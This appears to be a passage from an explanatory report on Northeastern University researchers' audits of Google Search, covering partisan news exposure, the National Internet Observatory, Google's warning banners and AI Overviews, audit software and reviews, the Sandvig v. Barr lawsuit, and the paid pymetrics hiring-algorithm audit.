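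Whether to adjust for queries depends on the research question. A study of whether Google treats two people differently when they type the same words has to remove the effect of the words. But if the question is whether supporters of the two parties end up with different news after a search, that effect should stay in, because queries already reflect people's views. A voter who searches for "border invasion" will get different pages from one who searches for "asylum rights" even if Google knows nothing about either of them. Trielli and Diakopoulos (2020) studied such partisan search terms in *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections* and described a "mainstreaming effect" in Google's results. In the Northeastern data, the gap was small even before the adjustment, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on it.

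The word "choice" fits the other two measures less well. Engagement includes visits to bookmarked sites and links from social media, so it reflects other companies' algorithms as well as users' preferences. Follows test choice more directly, because each person was choosing from a page the researchers had recorded. After the researchers adjusted for queries, strong Republicans still opened results further to the right than independents did, by 0.09 in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020. Strong Democrats did not differ significantly from independents, so this evidence of partisan choice within Google comes only from strong Republicans.

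Google's ranking also influences what people click, as do its snippets, the short extracts under each link. *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), which Wilson and Robertson co-wrote without Lazer, found that snippets generally amplified partisanship. The audience score cannot detect this because every page on a site gets the same score. Robertson and colleagues acknowledged that they would miss an unreliable article in *The New York Times*. They would also miss any tendency by Google to show conservatives and liberals different articles from the same newspaper. Only about 22% of the news sites on their list had an audience score.

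Hendrix called the samples "exceedingly small" compared with Google's user base. A few hundred people are enough to estimate an average gap roughly, so size matters less than self-selection. People who let researchers record their browsing may differ from those who refuse. In 2018 the researchers oversampled strong partisans, who made up 63% of the sample. The 2020 survey had quotas for race, gender and age, but the respondents who installed the extension were not a random subset. The extension also did not record activity on phones or in private windows, where people may search differently. Two samples from different survey companies, two years apart, still produced the same ordering of the partisan gaps, which is reassuring.

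In both years, people aged 65 and over saw more right-leaning news on Google than those aged 18 to 24, and in 2020 the difference persisted after adjustment for queries. Yotam Shmargad, a computational social scientist who was not involved in the study, said in Scientific American's *People, Not Google's Algorithm, Create Their Own Partisan 'Bubbles' Online* that "there might be some algorithmic bias happening across age groups". According to the article, the effect was slight and the oldest group made up only about a fifth of the participants. The age on a fake account had made no difference in the 2013 tests, so a more likely explanation is that older people live in different places or phrase their searches in ways the statistical summary did not capture.

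The researchers warned against concluding from the result that Google was blameless. Google had shown some participants highly partisan and unreliable news, and Robertson and colleagues noted that even a few such exposures can do harm. Co-author Katherine Ognyanova said in Rutgers' *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?* that the finding "doesn't let platforms like Google off the hook". Google told Scientific American that it does not design its search engine to infer users' political affiliation. Lazer thought it "quite plausible" that Google could have favoured the news sites each person already visits, and that people might even have been happier with the results, but the data showed that Google didn't do this. Wilson concluded, as Stening reported, that "we should probably be focusing on other kinds of problems".

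Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Novelty in News Search*, a separate audit of the 2020 election, summarizes earlier literature and describes fears of a filter bubble in search as overstated. It also cites evidence that Google's results lean modestly left, which can happen without personalization.

### The National Internet Observatory

The group had to recruit new people for each of these studies and stop collecting data when the study ended. Meanwhile, companies were closing the official channels through which researchers had obtained data. *Enhancing the ethics of user-sourced online data collection and sharing* (2023), by Meyer, Basl and colleagues including Choffnes, Wilson and Lazer, cited Twitter's withdrawal of special access for academics. It proposed collecting data from users and sharing it among many researchers. Choffnes, Wilson and Lazer lead the National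 Internet Observatory, which puts this proposal into practice.

The National Internet Observatory began collecting data with its browser extension in November 2022. In *For Researchers*, the Observatory reports that about 10,000 people have taken part and 2,000 to 3,000 are active. Some are paid recruits from survey companies, and others are unpaid volunteers. Any adult living in the United States can join.

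The extension records which sites people visit, which tab is active and whether they are actually using the browser. It also saves copies of selected pages and of content such as advertisements and social media posts. Choffnes leads the collection of phone data, which the election study lacked. Participants install an app, and a virtual private network (VPN) relays and records their phones' traffic. The Observatory links these data to survey answers, so researchers can compare, for example, how long older and younger people spend on a page.

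Participants must give informed consent, and they can use a private window to keep their browsing out of the record. The National Internet Observatory's *FAQ* describes them as pseudonymous rather than anonymous. The Observatory replaces names with numbers, but people who search for their own names add them to the data, and staff cannot remove every such clue. Researchers therefore analyse individual records only on the Observatory's secure computers and may take away only aggregated results.

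The terms for leaving are less generous. The election study's extension uninstalled itself when collection ended, but the Observatory has no planned end. People who leave are supposed to remove the software and send an email. The Observatory still keeps their data indefinitely, saying it must be able to tell who has opted out. That is a better reason for keeping an email address and a consent record than for keeping years of browsing history.

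Applicants for the National Internet Observatory's data need ethics training and an agreement signed by their institution, which can take months according to *NIO-VE*, the programme of a tutorial for network researchers. The Observatory's instructions for researchers limit access to academic institutions, but its FAQ also mentions journalists.

By May 2026, researchers could apply for data on Google and Bing searches, time spent on web pages, and people's conversations with the chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini, according to the National Internet Observatory's *Beyond APIs* (2026). The search data include the AI-written summaries that Google now puts above its links, which have changed the results page considerably since 2020. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing data of 900 US adults and found that about six in ten visited a search page with such a summary in March 2025. In tests for *How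 Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Google produced a summary for 51.5% of the queries that the researchers considered most typical of real users. Researchers can use an audience score to rate the sites a summary links to, but not the summary's wording.

The Observatory has so far publicized its data more than its findings. Both tutorial programmes advertise examples of research using the data, but neither reports any results.

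## How the methods reached other researchers

The group's methods had been spreading for years before the National Internet Observatory opened its data to other researchers. They spread mainly through former students, but also through published software, a guide to auditing and a lawsuit over fake accounts.

### From biased rankings to warning banners

Robertson had worked on search engines before he came to Northeastern. After a psychology degree, he joined the psychologist Robert Epstein, and the two studied whether biased rankings can change how people vote. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), Bandy's review of algorithm audits, reports that in one large experiment the number of people who said they would vote for the candidate favoured by the rankings rose by 39%. Researchers deliberately bias the rankings in such experiments, so the results show what a slanted search engine could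 do, but not whether Google is slanted. Bandy found that many search audits cite this effect as a reason for the audit.

Wilson and Lazer became Robertson's doctoral advisers, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Ronald E. Robertson*. In 2017 the three of them and Epstein published a study of whether revealing bias in search results to users weakens its effect. Robertson finished his doctorate in 2021, moved to Stanford and returned to studying warnings. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2017 study as part of the evidence that warnings generally help people judge poor or biased results, then examines when Google itself warns people.

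Google has placed a banner above some search results warning that they may not include reliable information on the topic. The researchers gathered 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media and ran all of them in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. About 1% of the result pages carried a banner, but nearly all of these banners said that Google had found no good match. The reliability warning appeared for only 301 queries in the first round and for none in the third, though the average quality score of the sites had risen only slightly, from 0.782 to 0.792. Many queries that had once triggered the warning still led to poor sites. The researchers suspect that Google dropped the warning in August 2024, a few months before a presidential election, but an outside audit can't establish why.

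They had also measured how unstable the banner was while it still existed. In June 2024 they repeated the 301 queries 73 times, about four and a half hours apart. On average, 3.2% of the queries with a warning had lost it by the next round, sometimes even though the search results were nearly identical. Random variation on that scale cannot explain why every banner had disappeared by September.

The study also found that the warning never appeared when users restricted a search to one website, even when that site was the conspiracy site Infowars. Anyone who wants to steer people toward unreliable pages could therefore avoid the warning by telling them to search that way.

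### Anikó Hannák and AI answers

Hannák's formal adviser was Mislove, but in the acknowledgements of her thesis, *Personalization in Online Services* (Hannak, 2016), she thanks Wilson for his help with the studies and Lazer for introducing her to interdisciplinary research. She also offers her method to other researchers and to regulators who want to audit algorithms. She now works at the University of Zurich, as does Desheng Hu, whom Wilson's curriculum vitae lists as his doctoral student from 2017.

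In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), Hu, Baumann, Hannák, Wilson and colleagues compared AI Overviews, the summaries Google writes above its links, with featured snippets, boxes that show an answer taken from a web page. They chose pregnancy and baby care as their topic because parents often act on what they read without asking a doctor.

The researchers took 1,037 questions from a public log of Bing searches. They also rewrote 157 yes-or-no questions in three ways, for example asking whether infants can have juice, whether juice is safe for them and whether it is unsafe. A script ran all 1,508 queries over two days in April 2025, from a New York address and without logging in, to avoid personalized answers. As a check, they collected results from five locations and found no significant differences.

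AI Overviews appeared for 84% of the queries and featured snippets for about a third. On the 322 pages that had both, human coders judged the two answers inconsistent 32% of the time. Only 1.8% of the pairs contradicted each other outright, such as one calling something safe and the other unsafe. In another 18.7% the numbers did not match, and in 11.8% the answers differed in some other way, such as how serious a risk was. A parent could therefore get two different answers from one page, but the study did not test whether either was medically correct.

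Only 11% of the AI Overviews and 7% of the snippets advised readers to consult a health professional. Hu and colleagues call this a critical lack but concede that there is no agreed standard for which questions need such advice. A question about when babies start to smile, for example, presumably doesn't need it.

For 118 of the rewritten questions, all three wordings produced an AI Overview. The researchers found no evidence that the overview's tone followed the question's wording, for example by giving a gloomier answer to a parent who expected bad news. They also found 157 AI Overviews that were in the code of results pages but not displayed, which suggests that Google wrote some answers and then withheld them. Sixteen percent of these hidden overviews were irrelevant to the query, compared with about 1% of the visible ones, and some contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material.

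### Software

The Northeastern group publishes code and data from its audits on its website. Its most general tool is WebSearcher, a free program described by Robertson and Wilson (2020). They wrote it because independent investigations of search engines had become more common but tools for them had not. WebSearcher saves a results page, splits it into parts such as news boxes, maps and ordinary links, and records the position of each. It recognizes 22 kinds of component, up from 14 in the 2018 audit. A later version, documented in PyPI's *Tools for conducting, collecting, and parsing web search*, can also operate a real browser.

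The clearest documented reuse is by Robertson, who used WebSearcher for the study of warning banners. His co-authors at Carnegie Mellon University were new to the work, but reuse by a program's own author is weak evidence of its wider influence.

Other teams have built their own tools. *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (2021) cites the Northeastern studies of 2013 and 2018, but its software is a separate browser extension that imitates an anonymous person searching for text, news, images and videos on several search engines. *Result Assessment Tool (RAT)* (2025) presents another independent package. Even the baby care audit, which Wilson co-authored, used a purpose-built crawler. Search companies keep changing their pages, so programs that read them soon break without maintenance. The idea of a matched control is easier to borrow than the software, perhaps because it needs no such upkeep.

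### A guide and two reviews

Robertson and Wilson also helped write a handbook, *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021). It explains how to choose a system to audit, collect data, measure personalization and handle legal and ethical problems, with search engines as the main example. The seven authors had carried out more than 35 audits between them. They included Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, who helped develop the 2014 typology of audits, so the handbook is as much their work as the Northeastern researchers'.

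Robertson, Williams and colleagues followed the handbook's recommendations. Danaë Metaxa, the handbook's lead author, and Hancock turned it into a policy brief for Stanford. Metaxa now teaches auditing at the University of Pennsylvania. Head and Metaxa's lecture slides for the course, *AI Auditing*, cite Metaxa's recent work on chatbots, including a 2026 study which found that language models make serious errors about whether abortion is legal.

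A review by Bandy found 62 audits published up to 2020. Another review, *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024), found 176 published up to the end of 2024, though it left out systems that the public cannot use directly, such as police software. The table shows the designs these audits used. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a few audits combined two designs.

| Design | Bandy's 62 audits | The later review's 176 audits |
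|---|---|---|
| Scraping without a simulated user | 30 (48%) | 87 (49%) |
| Simulated users (sock puppets) | 12 (19%) | 48 (27%) |
| Crowdsourcing | 16 (26%) | 32 (18%) |
| Tests that act on the live system, such as placing real advertisements | 3 (5%) | 10 (6%) |
| Reading the code | 4 (6%) | 1 (1%) |
| Experiments by the company itself | not counted separately | 3 (2%) |

The two reviews' categories do not match exactly. Urman and colleagues, for example, counted a study as personalized scraping whenever it imitated a user with particular characteristics, whatever software it ran on. In both reviews, though, about half of the audits collected a system's output without imitating a user. Bandy lists only the Northeastern group's 2013 and 2014 studies as using both hired users and fake accounts.

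Urman and colleagues found that the number of audits grew from fewer than five a year before 2017 to more than 30 in both 2023 and 2024. Coverage was uneven: of the 176 audits, 67 examined Google Search, 100 covered the United States and 132 used English. Only three included India, and none used Hindi. A finding about American politics on Google may not hold in a country with different parties and news sites, even if the algorithm is the same.

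### Sandvig v. Barr

Using fake accounts usually breaks a website's terms of service, and the US Department of Justice interpreted the federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as making that a crime. In June 2016 Wilson (but not Lazer) sued the government with Mislove, Sandvig, Karahalios and a journalism organization, arguing that the law violated their right to free speech.

Wilson and Mislove wanted to create fictitious job seekers and jobs on hiring websites to test whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked candidates. They planned to label the entries as fake so that no real applicant or employer would waste time on them. According to *Sandvig v. Sessions*, an earlier ruling in the case by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Sandvig and Karahalios planned to use bots with race-associated behaviour to see whether property websites showed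 the bots different homes. In 2018 the court dismissed every claim except Wilson and Mislove's free-speech claim about their own research.

The judge rejected the government's arguments that the two professors had no concrete plans and faced no real threat of prosecution. Wilson had already obtained funding and ethics approval, and the Justice Department had never ruled out charges. Mislove testified that he worried about exposing his students to prosecution.

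In March 2020, a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that violating a consumer website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Because this meant the planned research was legal, the judge dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the Constitution protects such research.

The ruling did not bind courts outside the District of Columbia, as the law firm ZwillGen noted in *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020), and websites could still sue researchers for breaking their terms. The court also issued no order to stop the government from prosecuting, so the plaintiffs appealed. In June 2021 the Supreme Court interpreted the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case from Georgia. The plaintiffs' lawyers saw this as confirming their victory and dropped the appeal, according to the ACLU of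 DC's *Sandvig v. Barr*. Any protection that auditors elsewhere in the country now have therefore comes mainly from *Van Buren*, although the Supreme Court mentioned the auditors' case as an example.

### An audit with the company's code

Wilson and Mislove have also worked with a company's permission. In the summer of 2020 they audited pymetrics, a startup that uses machine learning to screen job candidates. Pymetrics said it tested its models against the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines and retrained any that failed. Under this rule, every group's pass rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. For example, if men have the highest pass rate, at 50%, at least 40% of women should pass.

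In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson explains that pymetrics gave his team its source code, documentation and representative data but did not know in advance which tests the team would run. The team examined whether the code applied the rule as described, whether human error or malicious data could defeat it, and whether the company trained its models on demographic data. An outsider with fake accounts could not have tested most of this.

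The obvious objection is that pymetrics paid Northeastern for the audit, $104,000 according to Wilson's curriculum vitae. An auditor who hopes for more such contracts has a reason to be lenient. The university tried to limit this problem by publishing the agreements and reserving the right to publish the results. The audit team alone wrote the final report, which is public except for one redacted section. However, Frida Polli, a founder of pymetrics, is a co-author of a 2021 conference paper about the audit, which makes the work look less independent.

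The second objection is that the team mainly checked whether pymetrics did what it claimed. A screening test can satisfy the four-fifths rule and still be useless for predicting who will do a job well, or unfair to disabled applicants.

The 2021 handbook, which Wilson co-wrote, describes an algorithm audit as a test of a system without access to its internals. By that definition, the paid pymetrics study was not an audit. A 2021 New York City law requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. Head and Metaxa report that very few employers have done so, that many of the audits lack important demographic data and that nobody enforces the law.

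### Other beginnings

Several researchers were auditing algorithms before or alongside the Northeastern group. The earliest audit in Bandy's review is a 2012 study of online prices by Mikians and colleagues, who used sock puppets and found signs that sites treated "affluent" and "budget conscious" customers differently. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard searched Google for more than 2,000 names and reported in 2013 that ads suggesting an arrest record were up to 25% more likely to appear with names common among Black people. In a 2015 study using the tool AdFisher, Datta and colleagues found that Google showed more ads for high-paying jobs to simulated men than to simulated women. None of these projects depended on Northeastern's example, since the first two were under way by the time the 2013 Google study appeared, and AdFisher examined advertising, which that study did not.

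Sandvig and Karahalios also began independently but soon worked with Wilson. In 2016, they published a study with him of disputed borders on online maps and went to court with him.

Bandy's list of 62 audits gives a rough measure of the group's share. Wilson co-wrote five of the 11 audits from 2012 to 2016 and seven of the 51 later ones. Lazer co-wrote four of those twelve, or five if he contributed to the 2015 study of location. The list is incomplete, since it omits Wilson's study of Uber, but the group probably produced much of the early work, with most of the later growth coming from other researchers.

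Similar methods are weaker evidence of influence than citations or shared authors. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) recommends sock-puppet and crowdsourced audits to regulators, but its six methods closely follow Sandvig's five categories, with one addition. Google's dominance of search is reason enough to study it, so the field's concentration on Google doesn't show that others were following Lazer and Wilson. In their slides, Head and Metaxa begin the history of AI auditing with Sweeney and assign Sandvig's typology as reading. They include Wilson's study of résumé search engines but not the 2013 search study or the 2014 price study.

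The price work seems to have inspired fewer studies than the search work. Of the 176 audits in the later review, 10 concern online shopping and 78 concern search. Urman and colleagues found that price discrimination had received comparatively little attention in recent years.
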